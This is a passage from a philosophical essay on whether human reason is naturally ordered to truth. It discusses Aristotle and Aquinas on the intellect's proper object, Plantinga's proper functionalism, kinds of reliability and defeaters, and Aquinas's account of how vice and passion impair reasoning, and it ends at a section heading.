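# Is human reasoning naturally ordered to truth? Purpose, vice, evolution and the reliability of belief

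## What it means to say that reason is ordered to truth

Defenders of the thesis that human reason is ordered to truth hold that truth is the natural purpose of the capacities that produce beliefs, such as perception, memory and reasoning, which philosophers call cognitive faculties. On this view, a false belief is a failure of the faculty that produced it, much as a feeble pulse is a failure of the heart. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and Thomas Aquinas made it part of his account of the human intellect in the thirteenth century. Many of its modern critics argue from evolution or from experiments on how people reason.

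The question of whether reason is ordered to truth comes up whenever someone gets something wrong. If a woman misremembers where she parked her car, most people would call that a failure of memory without having checked how often memory gets such things right. They assume that memory has a purpose. That purpose may be accuracy, or it may be something accuracy often helps with, like staying alive or winning other people over. Memory may also have no purpose and just be something the brain does. In any of these cases, she still has to decide how far to trust her memory next time.

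### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Four different claims tend to travel together in discussions of this subject:

- Reason is for truth (an end).
- Reason usually reaches truth (reliability).
- Belief is by definition directed at truth (an aim).
- People ought to believe truths (a norm).

A thing's end sets the standard for its success but leaves open how often it meets that standard. A corkscrew is for opening bottles even if it breaks every cork. Reliability, by contrast, depends on how often a process succeeds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that produces mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. In principle, someone could establish that a process is reliable by counting the true and false beliefs it produces, without taking a view on what the process is for.

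The thesis that belief aims at truth is about a kind of mental state, whereas ends and reliability belong to the faculties that produce it. The philosopher Bernard Williams popularized the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains the idea by contrasting belief with imagination, since there is nothing wrong with imagining that snow is black but something wrong with believing it. Defenders of the thesis think that this liability to be mistaken is part of what makes a state a belief. On their view, every belief necessarily aims at truth, but all of a person's beliefs could still be false, so the thesis gives no assurance that beliefs are accurate.

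The norm concerns what people ought to believe. People confuse it with the aim of belief partly because some philosophers explain that aim as a norm that belongs to belief as the rules about legal moves belong to chess. But a person can think that people ought to believe truths for other reasons, for instance because true beliefs help them get what they want, without having any view about the nature of belief.

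Different evidence bears on each claim. If most people fail a logic puzzle, that counts against the reliability of their reasoning on puzzles of that kind. It doesn't count against the norm, because the experimenters apply that norm when they mark the answers wrong. It also doesn't settle whether reasoning has truth as its end, because a thing can fail at what it is for.

### Where end and reliability come apart

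Thomas Aquinas, in *Whether the intellect can be false?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, held that every faculty has a proper object, which it is directed at by nature. For sight this is colour, and sight does not go wrong about colour unless something hinders the organ. A healthy eye looking at a lemon in good light, for example, has colour as its end and is also reliable about it. Cases like this are probably why it is so natural to infer one from the other.

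Aquinas supplied the exception himself. A patient with a fever tastes something sweet and judges it bitter, because, in the medical language of the time, ill humours have vitiated the tongue. Vitiation impairs the working of a power and leaves the power itself in place. The patient's sense of taste is still for telling sweet from bitter, which is exactly why the report counts as an error, but for as long as the fever lasts nobody should rely on it. (Errors of the intellect need another explanation, since Aquinas thought that the intellect has no bodily organ for a fever to spoil.)

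False hope can come from a mind that is working properly. In *Warrant and Proper Function*, the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga (1993) describes a patient who is more confident of recovery than the statistics allow. If the disease kills nine people in ten, she would give anyone else who had it about a one in ten chance of surviving, but she rates her own chances much higher. If this optimism helps people to survive, and the mechanism behind it exists for that reason, then the mechanism has a proper function, meaning something that it is supposed to do, whether a designer or natural selection gave it that role. It is performing that function even though the belief it produces is inaccurate. Plantinga adds that if the illness happened to disable the mechanism, the patient would reach the accurate estimate because of a malfunction.

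Advanced mathematics, by contrast, may be about as accurate as human thinking gets, yet it is hard to believe that proving theorems about infinite sets ever helped anyone's ancestors to leave more children. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection alongside Darwin, found such abilities puzzling. One answer is that they came along with others that did help with survival or reproduction, such as planning or working out what other people think. Similarly, the heart pumps blood but also makes a thumping sound that, as far as anyone knows, does nothing. If mathematical ability is a by-product of this sort, natural selection never gave it the end of getting theorems right. A follower of Aquinas would reply that the intellect has truth as its end in mathematics as everywhere else, whatever selection favoured.

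A faculty can be for truth and in good order and still be unreliable. The earlier examples don't show this, because the tongue was sick and the patient's optimism was never for truth. Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, illustrate it with a story adapted from David Hume. A well-meaning but incompetent angel sets out to design creatures capable of knowledge. Their faculties are for truth and work according to plan, but most of their beliefs are absurd. This is why Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) lists success as a separate condition for a true belief to be knowledge. The faculties must work properly, in a suitable environment, according to a plan that aims at truth, and the plan must also be good at achieving that aim.

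### Reliable about what, and where

A faculty is reliable only within particular domains, so even a healthy eye has limits. Aquinas noted that the sun can look a foot across, and that a person can take vinegar for honey because the colour is the same. The same eye may, at the same moment, judge colour very well and the size of distant objects very badly.

Whether reason reaches the truth also depends on the surroundings. In one of Plantinga's examples, a person passes a thorough cognitive check-up and then wakes on a planet near Alpha Centauri. Elephants there are invisible to humans and give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. When an elephant wanders past, the visitor forms that belief. The visitor's faculties are sound but in the wrong environment, like a car that will not run under water.

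Reliability is therefore the tendency of a faculty to produce mostly true beliefs in a stated domain and environment. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, finds that Plantinga requires more than two thirds of beliefs to be true in the case of memory and, a few pages later, at least three quarters. Neels suspects that the exact figure is not the point, since a reliable faculty need not always be right but must be right more than half the time.

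Some errors may even be part of a good design. A straight stick looks bent in water to anyone with normal eyes. Plantinga suggests that a visual system immune to every such illusion might have serious drawbacks, such as requiring an unmanageably large brain, so a designer (or natural selection) would do better to accept a few mistakes. A harder problem is how finely to divide up the faculties. Imagine a brain tumour that fills its victim with wild beliefs, one of which is that he has a brain tumour. The process that produces these beliefs is very unreliable if we describe it broadly, but it is never wrong if we describe it only as the process by which tumours of this kind cause people to believe that they have one. Even so, hardly anyone would say that the victim knows about his tumour. Anyone who says flatly that human reasoning is or is not reliable has already chosen how broadly to describe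 it.

### Avoiding errors and not missing truths

The word "reliability" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished two kinds, which Nanay (2023) states as conditional probabilities in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*. Here *p* is some fact and Bel(*p*) is the belief that *p*. A system has high "Cartesian" reliability if Pr(*p* | Bel(*p*)) is high, meaning that when it produces the belief, the belief is probably true. It has high "Jamesian" reliability if Pr(Bel(*p*) | *p*) is high, meaning that when the fact obtains, the system probably produces the belief. The first measures how well a system avoids false beliefs, and the second how well it avoids missing truths.

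Smoke alarms show how far the two can diverge. The invented figures that follow compare three alarms in a large building that has a fire on 10 nights out of 1,000.

| Alarm | Fires detected | False alarms | Share of soundings that were right | Share of fires detected | Nights right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 91% |
| Insensitive | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 99.6% |
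| Dead battery | 0 | 0 | no soundings | 0% | 99% |

The sensitive alarm never misses a fire, but it gives 90 false alarms, nine for every fire it detects. The insensitive alarm gives no false alarms but misses four fires. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one to buy, since an alarm with a dead battery would be more accurate than the sensitive one. The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The sensitive alarm is better if a missed fire is more than 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm (90 divided by 4), as it clearly is in most buildings.

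Believers face the same trade-off. William James, after whom Godfrey-Smith named the second kind of reliability, insisted that "know the truth" and "avoid error" are two separate commandments. Wayne Riggs later illustrated the conflict with two quality inspectors at a widget company. In a year, one releases a single good widget and no defective ones, while the other releases 90,000 good widgets and 10,000 defective ones. Which inspector did better depends on how the company weighs its two goals, and Riggs thinks the same is true of people who believe too little and people who believe too much. Treanor (2019), in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, rejects the comparison. He argues that truth is a single goal and that philosophers went wrong when they began to count beliefs as one would count widgets.

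In debates over evolution, "reliable" usually has its Cartesian sense, as in Neels's reading of Plantinga. The sense is worth checking each time, because a mind could miss many truths and still be right about most of what it believes.

### Defeaters

A man is sure he would remember if he had run around campus last night without his trousers. Then a friend tells him how much he had to drink. In this example from Neels, the friend's report is a defeater, which is something a person learns that makes it irrational to keep holding a belief as before. The man may well not have made the run, but he can no longer treat his lack of any memory of it as evidence that he didn't.

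Plantinga, following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false. For example, someone reads in a guidebook that the University of Aberdeen dates from 1405, and later finds the date 1495 in an authoritative history. An undercutting defeater is a reason not to trust the grounds for a belief. A visitor to a factory might see objects that look red on an assembly line, and then hear from a member of staff that red lamps are shining on them to show up flaws. The visitor now has a reason not to trust how the objects look, but no reason to think they are some other colour. The friend's report about the drinking is also undercutting, whereas a video of the run would be rebutting.

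A rebutting defeater often gives a person a new belief to replace the old one. An undercutting defeater may not, and then it is sensible to suspend judgment until better evidence turns up. Most arguments that appeal to the evolutionary origin of a belief are undercutting. They are meant to show that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, rather than that it is false.

A defeater can itself be defeated, as when the visitor learns that the lamps were off that day. Some things that displace a well-supported belief are not defeaters. The hopeful patient's optimism displaces the belief that her statistics support, but Plantinga prefers to call the statistics "overridden", because the optimism serves survival rather than truth.

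### The main positions

Aristotle wrote that "the proper work of the intellect is truth", and Aquinas agreed, treating error as a lapse in a power naturally directed to truth. Philosophers who hold that belief aims at truth locate this aim in the nature or the concept of belief, though they disagree about whether it is a purpose, a norm or something weaker. Others hold that natural selection gave our faculties the biological function of producing true beliefs.

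Daniel Dennett held that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true. Stephen Stich replied that selection depends only on reproduction, so it may well favour a cautious creature that is usually wrong about danger. Nanay holds that selection favours accuracy in the representations that directly guide action, but not in general. Some psychologists think human reasoning serves mainly to persuade other people and evaluate their arguments.

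Plantinga argues that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism (in his sense, the view that there is no God or anything like God), and who sees what follows from the combination, has a defeater for trusting any of their faculties. Debunkers make a more selective case. They argue that a belief is unjustified if the process that explains it does not track truth, a pattern of argument that Scientific American's *The Evolution of Common Sense* credits to the philosopher Guy Kahane. Some philosophers hold that nobody can argue for the reliability of reason without relying on reason, but they disagree about how worrying this is.

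## Aristotle and Aquinas on truth as the good of the intellect

Aristotle opened his *Metaphysics* with the claim that all people "by nature desire to know". His evidence was the pleasure they take in their senses. He said that people enjoy looking at things even when they don't intend to act on what they see, and that they like sight best because it shows them the most differences between things. But this is evidence about what people want, and someone can badly want to know something and still get it wrong.

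Aristotle's claim about the intellect itself comes in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he held that a thing's virtue depends on its proper work, as a knife's depends on cutting. In Book 6 he divided the rational part of the soul in two. One part contemplates things that cannot change, and its good and bad states are truth and falsity. The other deliberates about what to do, so a good choice needs both true reasoning and right desire. A doctor who means to cure a patient but is wrong about the dose chooses badly, and so does a doctor who knows the dose and means to kill. Aristotle concluded that truth is the work of both parts, and that their virtues are the states in which they grasp it.

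Treanor, who took his paper's title from these lines, connects them with the modern idea that truth is the goal of belief. Aristotle's claim doesn't require anyone to have that goal in mind. A man may not want to know his cholesterol level, but if he believes something false about it, his intellect has still done its work badly.

Aquinas agreed that truth is the good of the intellect and falsehood its evil, and he explained how the intellect came to have this good. Stump (1991), in *Aquinas on the Foundations of Knowledge*, collects the texts in which Aquinas says that God made human beings in his own image, and that they bear this image because they can understand. In his view, God also fitted the human body to serve the soul in understanding.

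### The argument from proper object

Aquinas inherited statements about the intellect that were hard to reconcile. Aristotle had written that the intellect is always right, but also that truth and falsehood arise wherever it puts concepts together. Augustine had written that a person who is mistaken about a thing does not understand it, which seems to mean that nobody's understanding is ever false. In the two articles translated as *Thomas Aquinas on whether the Intellect Can Be False*, Aquinas looked for a sense in which all these statements could be true.

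In one of them (question 17, article 3 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*) he begins by explaining what knowing is. A thing is what it is because of its form, roughly the organisation that makes it a thing of its kind. A man who lacks two feet is still a man, because his form makes him a man but does not guarantee him two feet. Aquinas thought knowing works in a similar way. Sight takes on a likeness of colour, and the intellect takes on a likeness of a thing's essence, which is what the thing is. A faculty cannot be wrong about something whose likeness it has taken on, though it can be wrong about whatever follows from it or happens to go along with it.

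Question 85, article 6 has the argument from proper object, which bears more directly on whether reason is ordered to truth:

1. Every faculty is by its nature directed to its proper object.
2. Things that are directed to each other by nature always stand in the same relation.
3. So for as long as a faculty exists, its judgment about its proper object does not fail.
4. The proper object of the intellect is the "quiddity" of a material thing, meaning what it is (a dog, say, or a stone).
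5. So the intellect, strictly speaking, does not go wrong about what a material thing is.

The move from constancy to success looks doubtful, because a clock that always runs ten minutes slow is also constant. Rászlai (2001), in *Aquinas on the Infallibility of the Intellect*, suggests that the missing premise is one Aquinas seems to presuppose, that cognitive powers are directed to gathering information about the world. If they do this by nature and always act in the same way, they always succeed. The argument therefore assumes that the intellect is for knowing things and tries to derive a kind of reliability from that, so it doesn't help someone who doubts the assumption.

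The feverish patient who finds sweet things bitter seems to be a counterexample, since he still has his sense of taste and it is wrong about flavour. Aquinas called such errors accidental because the organ is at fault, and he thought them fairly rare. With this qualification, the argument can show only that when a sense is wrong about its proper object, something other than the power itself is to blame.

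Aquinas thought that the intellect was safe even from accidents that affect bodily organs, because it has no organ. This is hard to accept given what a stroke can do to a person's understanding. His partial answer was that the intellect works on images that come from the senses, so damage to the body can cut off its supply of images.

### Where error gets in

Colour is the proper object of sight because no other sense detects it. Size and shape are "common" objects, since touch detects them as well. Sight also has "accidental" objects, which it perceives only because they happen to go with something visible. A note to the English translation of Aquinas's articles illustrates this with a sugar cube. A person looking at the cube sees something white, sees its shape, and by coincidence sees something sweet. In good conditions a healthy eye won't be wrong about the white, but the person could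 be wrong about the shape and the sweetness, since the supposed sugar cube could be a slightly elongated prism of salt.

When the sun looks a foot across, Aquinas thought, the error is about a common object. He thought sight was even more prone to error about accidental objects, as when we see bile (or vinegar, in some translations), take it for honey and judge it sweet.

Essence is to the intellect what colour is to sight. When the intellect merely forms the concept of a dog, it makes no claim about dogs that could be false. Error becomes possible when it affirms or denies something, because it may attribute to a thing a feature that does not follow from its essence or even conflicts with it. For example, a person can have the concept of a dog and wrongly judge that no dog can swim. Error is also possible in reasoning, where the intellect moves from one judgment to another.

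A definition is supposed to state an essence, yet people get definitions wrong. Aquinas argued that such mistakes contain a hidden judgment. Someone may apply a correct definition to the wrong thing, for instance by defining a triangle as one would a circle. Or someone may combine notions that don't fit together, as in "rational four-footed animal". Whoever forms this definition has in effect judged that some rational animal has four feet, which Aquinas thought impossible. When an essence is simple, there is nothing to combine wrongly, so the intellect either grasps it or misses it altogether, and missing it is ignorance rather than error.

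Unlike the senses, the intellect can also recognise when its own cognition is false. The sun looks a foot wide even to an astronomer, who has to use her intellect to judge that it isn't.

### When the will decides

People cannot help accepting some truths. Anyone who grasps what a whole and a part are will agree that the whole is greater than the part. Aquinas thought that a proper demonstration compels assent in the same way, but that much of what people believe has no such backing.

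Aquinas's model for belief without compelling evidence was religious faith. Allan (1997) explains in *The Epistemology of St. Thomas Aquinas with Special Reference to Summa Theologiae* that Aquinas compared the believer with people who doubt, suspect or hold an opinion. Like them, the believer does not see the truth clearly, but the believer assents as firmly as someone with a proof. The will supplies this firmness. Aquinas wrote in another work that belief results from something "enough to move the will but not enough to move the understanding".

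Aquinas gave the will a part in ordinary opinion too. He says in the *Summa* (II-II, q. 1, a. 4) that when the object does not settle the matter, a person assents by choosing one side over the other. The assent is opinion if the person still has some fear that the other side is right, and faith if not. Suppose a woman's brother is accused of theft and the evidence is mixed. She can't make herself doubt that two and two are four, but she can believe her brother is innocent because she wants him to be.

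The philosopher James Ross extended this account to nearly everything people learn from experience. On his reading, everyday empirical knowledge is "disciplined wishful thinking that is true". People accept it because it fits with what they already believe and because they gain something by accepting it. Allan finds this fanciful. He objects that Aquinas gave the will such a role only in faith, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the passage on opinion. His objection that Aquinas never made coherence among beliefs a test of what people can claim to know is stronger.

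Allan also asks how anyone could will themselves to believe something. The sister can't simply decide that her brother is innocent, but she can reread his alibi and leave his bank statements in their envelope. Aquinas held that the will can direct what a person thinks about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* gives the example of choosing whether to dwell on how rewarding a task would be or on how tiring. After a few weeks of such choices, the sister might sincerely believe that her brother is innocent, while a fairer person with the same brother and the same evidence might not. Character can affect belief in this way, which is why Aquinas could hold that vice damages a person's thinking even though the intellect is by nature ordered to truth.

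### How much the guarantee covers

Aquinas's guarantee against error covers the grasp of what a thing is, which scholars call simple apprehension, and the first principles that anyone sees to be true on understanding their terms. Most everyday beliefs, such as the belief that the milk has gone off or that a colleague is annoyed, are judgments that fall outside this guarantee and can be mistaken.

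A genuine first principle is always true, but no simple test will tell a person whether she has one. Stump points out that, on Aquinas's view, people can use a word well without understanding it deeply enough to see what follows. They may then reject a real principle or mistake something false for one. Each science also needs its own principles, which people reach by generalising from particular cases, and Aquinas knew that this method does not guarantee its results.

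In *What Is the Knowledge of Infallible Truth?*, Régis quotes a passage in which Aquinas says that error seems even more natural to people, as they actually are, than knowledge. They fall into error by themselves but need teachers to reach the truth, and they spend longer in error. Elsewhere Aquinas remarked that no philosopher had ever fully investigated the nature of a single fly. But he also thought that nobody misses the truth completely, because everyone has the first principles. So he could hold both that truth is the intellect's natural end and that people are wrong much of the time.

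Scholars disagree about how much the intellect gets right even in simple apprehension. Simple apprehension can't be false in one sense, because it asserts nothing. But Rászlai notes that Aquinas also calls it "always true", which is a stronger claim. On the weaker reading of that claim, which Rászlai attributes to Étienne Gilson, Bernard Lonergan and Alasdair MacIntyre, a person's first concepts of natural kinds may be inadequate, and later inquiry may force her to revise them. On Lonergan's version, she gets only something like the content of her own idea right at the start.

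The fever is a problem for this reading. If the guarantee covered only how things seem, the patient would be right, because the sweet thing does taste bitter to him, but Aquinas counted him as wrong. Rászlai concludes that the senses, when they are working properly, get the actual qualities of things right, and that the intellect likewise grasps their real essences. He means that the intellect sorts things into the right kinds before it can define them, much as people could pick out gold before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

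This fits the texts well, but it is less convincing as an account of human thought. Rászlai says that people need not expect to rework these first classifications later, but for a long time many people classed whales as fish. A defender could reply that "whales are fish" is a judgment and so was never guaranteed to be true. That reply saves the doctrine, but if sorting whales with fish doesn't count as a failure of simple apprehension, it is hard to say what people gain from being safe from such a failure.

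Norman Kretzmann, an American historian of medieval philosophy, accepted this consequence. He called the intellect's first grasp of a thing the "alpha cognition", and in a passage that Allan quotes he said that it leaves a person "in a state close to total ignorance" about the thing. A child who has just acquired the concept of a star has an alpha cognition of stars. An astronomer has moved some way towards the "omega cognition", a complete scientific understanding of what a star is. All the judging and reasoning, which can go wrong, comes between the two. Kretzmann's reading makes the claim of infallibility easy to believe, mainly because the claim then covers so little.

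### Was Aquinas a reliabilist?

Stump and Kretzmann think that Aquinas was nevertheless optimistic about human faculties much more broadly. Stump argued against Plantinga and Nicholas Wolterstorff, who had read Aquinas as a classical foundationalist. On their reading, people derive all other knowledge from truths that are self-evident or evident to the senses. Stump replied that this confuses knowledge in general with what Aquinas called *scientia*, a special understanding of why things are so. Someone standing on the moon could see the earth's shadow fall across it and know that an eclipse was happening, but only a person who understood the general cause of eclipses would have *scientia* of it.

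Stump proposed that Aquinas was an externalist "with reliabilist elements" rather than a foundationalist. Externalists hold that what makes a belief knowledge can be something the believer is unable to check by reflection. On Stump's reading, Aquinas held that people know things when they use the faculties God gave them, as God meant them to be used, in the world he made them for. She notes that this is close to the theory Plantinga himself went on to develop. Kretzmann agreed, and he traced the confidence that human faculties are reliable to the Christian belief in a good creator, and the account of how they work largely to Aristotle.

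Scott MacDonald read the same texts in nearly the opposite way. He took Aquinas to be an internalist, for whom a belief is justified only if the person has access to the grounds for it. MacDonald relied heavily on the intellect's ability to reflect on its own judgments and see whether they are true. Allan complains that Stump and MacDonald thanked each other for comments on their papers, but neither replied to the other's interpretation. Allan finds internalist and foundationalist elements in Aquinas but thinks Aquinas's account of perception is closest to Plantinga's. That seems reasonable, because Aquinas can hold that people are able to check some of their judgments without holding that they must do so before they can know anything.

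The reliabilist reading explains why Aquinas wrote so little about scepticism. Stump compares a theory of knowledge to a manual for racing drivers. A driver who believed that God had built her car and wanted her to win would worry less about crashing and more about how to go faster. Aquinas, similarly, was more interested in how to gain deep understanding than in how to be sure of avoiding mistakes. He did need to explain why people make errors. He held that human beings before the Fall could not have had a single false opinion, and that every error since has been either guilt or punishment.

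The trouble is that nobody can test a car if every crash counts as the driver's fault. Stump's Aquinas says that human faculties are reliable when people use them as God intended, but someone deciding whether to trust her memory wants to know how reliable it is in the hands of the person she actually is. His remarks about how long people spend in error suggest that he would have given her a cautious answer. (There is also a worry about circularity, since people must use these same faculties to find out whether God made them.)

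### Do natural powers have ends?

All of this depends on the premise that natural powers are for something, and many people now think modern science has refuted it. Aristotle thought that a stone falls because it tends towards its natural place. Physicists since Newton have explained the fall by gravity, without giving the stone a destination. Light that strikes a retina sets off chemical changes that obey the same laws whether or not the person goes on to judge correctly, and nothing in those laws makes a correct judgement a success. If physics leaves nothing out, sight has effects but no purpose, and the argument from proper object lacks a premise it needs.

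Régis knew that scientists prefer to speak of "nature" rather than "natures". Thomists reply that nobody can identify a power without saying what it is a power to do. Solubility, for example, is the power to dissolve, and a chemist could not describe it without mentioning dissolving. Likewise, sight is the power to see colours and the intellect is the power to grasp what things are. Thomists conclude that scientists rely on powers directed to particular results whenever they describe what things can do, even if they don't call those results ends.

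This is a good reply to anyone who thinks directedness is an outdated superstition, but Aquinas needs more. Salt that stays in its jar and never dissolves is not defective, and although arsenic can poison people, doing so is not its good. To call a false belief a failure of the intellect, rather than just one of its products, a Thomist has to show that truth is the intellect's good as well as something it can reach.

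Régis thought that truth and error are not on a par, and compared them to health and disease, and to sight and blindness. People understand blindness as the lack of sight, not sight as the lack of blindness, and nobody could explain what a false belief is without mentioning truth. But this doesn't show that the faculty producing beliefs is for truth. Nobody could explain what a forged banknote is without mentioning real ones, yet a forger's press is not for printing real ones. Similarly, a faculty that existed to keep people cheerful could produce true or false beliefs without being for truth.

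Aquinas had other grounds for his premise. He held that every agent acts for an end, and he compared the natural tendencies of things to the flight of an arrow, which gets its direction from the archer. Someone who believes that God directs things in this way has a reason to think that the intellect is for truth. Anyone else who wants to keep that idea has to explain the intellect's end differently, usually by natural selection.

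## How vice impairs reason, according to Aquinas and his critics

A vice is a settled disposition to act, desire or think badly, and Aquinas held that some vices make people worse at finding the truth. This creates a problem for his view that the intellect has truth as its natural end. If vices can weaken the intellect's direction to truth, it seems that enough of them could destroy that direction. A thoroughly wicked person's false beliefs would then not count as failures, because their intellect would no longer have truth as its end.

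Aquinas held that vice impairs reason without destroying the power to reason, much as a fever impairs the sense of taste. He developed this view as part of his theology of sin, and some of it depends on the story of Adam and Eve, but much of his account of how vice interferes with thinking can be understood without that story.

### What sin takes away and what it leaves

In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas distinguished three meanings of "the good of human nature" (I-II, q. 85, a. 1). The first is human nature itself, with its powers, such as the intellect and the will. The second is the natural inclination to virtue, which people have because they are rational. The third is "original justice", a gift from God that kept the first human beings' reason subject to God and their desires subject to their reason. Aquinas held that sin leaves human nature and its powers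 whole but weakens the inclination to virtue, and that Adam lost original justice completely for everyone.

The inclination weakens through habit, because each act makes similar acts easier, and a person who becomes more inclined to one thing becomes less inclined to its opposite. A clerk who pads one expense claim will find the next one easier to pad, and an honest claim harder to write.

Aquinas held that the loss of original justice also left four wounds, a list he credited to Bede, an eighth-century English monk. The wound in the will is malice. In one part of the appetite it is weakness in the face of difficulty, and in the other it is disordered desire for pleasure. In reason it is ignorance, insofar as reason "is deprived of its order to the true". Aquinas added that each person's own sins deepen these wounds, and that sin obscures reason "especially in practical matters".

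Aquinas's phrase about the order to the true is awkward for him, because if the intellect is directed to truth by its nature, and sin leaves the powers of the soul whole, sin should not be able to remove that direction. By "order" he probably means being in good condition to reach an end, rather than having the end at all. A compass with a magnet beside it is still an instrument for finding north, although its reading is unreliable. This interpretation fits his statement that the powers lack their proper order only "as it were". It also fits the word "wound", which implies that the power is damaged but still exists.

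### Damage without a limit

In the next article, Aquinas considered why repeated sin doesn't completely use up the inclination to virtue. People can always sin again, and anything finite will eventually run out if someone keeps taking pieces from it.

Some of his predecessors had answered with a mathematical argument from Aristotle. If each sin removed the same amount *d* from an inclination of size *L*, nothing would be left after *L*/*d* sins. But if each sin removed half of what remained, *L*/2ⁿ would be left after *n* sins, which is never zero. Aquinas rejected this answer because it makes every sin less harmful than the one before. A man's tenth murder, for example, would do 1/512 of the damage of his first. Aquinas thought a later sin could well do more damage than an earlier one if it was graver.

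Aquinas proposed that sin weakens the inclination to virtue by putting obstacles between the inclination and its end, without removing any part of the inclination itself. There is no limit to how many obstacles a person can add, so the inclination can keep weakening indefinitely, but its root, the person's rational nature, remains intact. Aquinas compared this to a transparent body under clouds, which stays transparent however thick the clouds become and would let the light through if they cleared. He made a similar point about the blind, who still belong to a kind of animal that naturally sees.

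The comparison depends on the claim that vice never damages the root. Aquinas argued that sin cannot remove a person's rationality, because a creature without reason would be unable to sin. But this shows only that anyone who still sins is still rational, not that sin cannot destroy reason. A man might drink until he had ruined his capacity to reason, and stop sinning because he had lost it.

Aquinas would have said that such a man keeps his reason and has lost only the use of it, as he said of the insane. The reply is consistent, but it means that no behaviour, however irrational, could show that the root had gone. The claim follows from his view of what a human being is, so it can't independently support that view. His other evidence was that even the damned feel remorse, which they could not do without some inclination to virtue, but nobody can check whether they feel it.

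### How vice gets in the way

The simplest obstacle to reasoning is distraction. Later in the *Summa* (II-II, q. 15), Aquinas argued that people understand best when they can free their minds from sensory images, and that pleasure fixes their attention on whatever they are enjoying. He blamed gluttony and lust in particular, because he thought the pleasures of food and sex were the strongest bodily pleasures.

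According to Aquinas, gluttony leads to "dulness of sense", a weakness in thinking about spiritual things. A person with a dull mind needs many explanations to see what a sharper person sees at once, and even then misses some of it. Lust, which Aquinas considered more absorbing, leads to "blindness of mind", which shuts out knowledge of spiritual things almost entirely.

Aquinas qualified this claim. In translation, he says that bodily vices affect a person's intellectual faculties "not by altering them, but by impeding their operation". Someone who can't follow a lecture because of toothache has not become less intelligent, and can follow the next one once the tooth is treated. On this account the glutton's intellect is similarly impeded, but by a habit, which takes longer to remove.

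A person can also be blind to something by not attending to it. Aquinas thought that people understand many things through a principle they already grasp, and that they can attend to that principle or not. Suppose a landlord knows that he must not endanger his tenants. He may deliberately keep the thought out of his mind because he would then have to replace an expensive boiler. Or he may be so busy buying his next building that he never thinks about the boiler. Aquinas counted both kinds of inattention as sins. He also thought that everyone loves truth as such, but that a person can hate a particular truth because it would keep him from something he loves more.

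Passion impairs reason more quickly. In another part of the *Summa*, *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*, Aquinas asked how anyone can do what he knows to be wrong. Socrates thought this never happens, since people choose only what they believe to be good. Aquinas agreed that people choose only what seems good to them in some respect, but he thought experience plainly shows them acting against their own knowledge. He reconciled the two by observing that people often know things they aren't thinking about, as a geometer still knows his theorems when his mind is on something else. They can also know a general rule but fail to apply it to a particular case.

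He took from Aristotle the idea that a weak-willed person has four propositions available. Aquinas gave the two general ones, and the particular ones are easy to supply:

1. No fornication is lawful.
2. This would be fornication.
3. Pleasure is to be pursued.
4. This would be pleasant.

The first two propositions together imply that the man should stop, and the last two imply that he should go ahead. Passion keeps him from putting the first two together, so he draws his conclusion from the others. Aquinas thought passion does this partly by distracting the man and partly by pulling him towards the opposite of what he knows in general. It also changes his body, much as sleep or drink would, so that he cannot use his reason freely. If he says that he shouldn't go ahead, this proves little, because drunk people sometimes say profound things that they are in no state to judge.

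A passion differs from a vice because it passes, and afterwards the man may see clearly what he has done. But Aquinas thought that each surrender to passion makes the next more likely. Once giving in has become a settled habit, he may no longer see clearly even between episodes. Aristotle wrote more bluntly in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that vice destroys the starting point of action, meaning the end a person acts for, and that a man ruined by pleasure fails to see it. Aquinas, who thought the root could not be destroyed, would have called this blindness rather than destruction.

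These obstacles harm a person's beliefs in different ways. The glutton and the busy landlord mostly miss truths because they never think about certain subjects, though the beliefs they do hold might all be correct. The man overcome by passion reaches a false judgment about what to do. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, distraction lowers "Jamesian" reliability and passion lowers "Cartesian" reliability. So even if Aquinas was right about all these obstacles, someone could have many distracting vices and still be right about most of what she believes.

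### The German raiders

People can also pick up a corrupted judgment from those around them. In the question *Of The Natural Law*, Aquinas discussed the moral principles that human reason can discover for itself. He thought that everyone knows the most general ones, such as that people should do good and avoid evil. The more detailed principles follow from these and have exceptions. For instance, people should usually return what someone has left with them for safekeeping, but not if the owner wants it back to attack their country.

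Aquinas held that nothing can erase the general principles of natural law from the human heart, although passion can stop a person from applying them. He thought people could lose the more detailed principles altogether, through bad arguments, bad customs or corrupt habits. He gave the example of the ancient Germans, who, according to Julius Caesar, did not consider theft wrong.

Caesar's account in *Gallic War* is slightly different. He wrote that the Germans attached no disgrace to robberies committed outside their own state's borders, and that they defended these raids as a way to train the young and prevent laziness. They also thought it impious to harm a guest. Caesar recorded this while describing his own conquest of Gaul.

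*What About Those Ignorant German Tribesmen?*, a post on the philosophy blog The Underground Thomist, tries to defend the example. It points out that Aquinas's word, *latrocinium*, means banditry rather than theft in general, and argues that the Germans knew it was wrong to rob their neighbours but failed to count other tribes as neighbours. As evidence, it cites Caesar's report that people who burned victims to please their gods preferred to burn thieves and bandits, but that passage is about the Gauls. Caesar went on to say that the Germans differed greatly from the Gauls in these matters and cared little for sacrifices. The rest of the argument still holds, since there would be little point in saying that robbery abroad carried no disgrace if robbery at home carried none either.

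On this reading, the case suits Aquinas quite well. The Germans had the general principle but went wrong in a detailed conclusion about whom it covered, and because they lived by raiding, they had an obvious motive to make that mistake. But there is no sign that corrupt habits produced the belief. A boy who grew up in one of these tribes would have learned that raiding was honourable before he was old enough to have any habits. The belief could equally have come first and led to the habits.

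### What vice leaves alone

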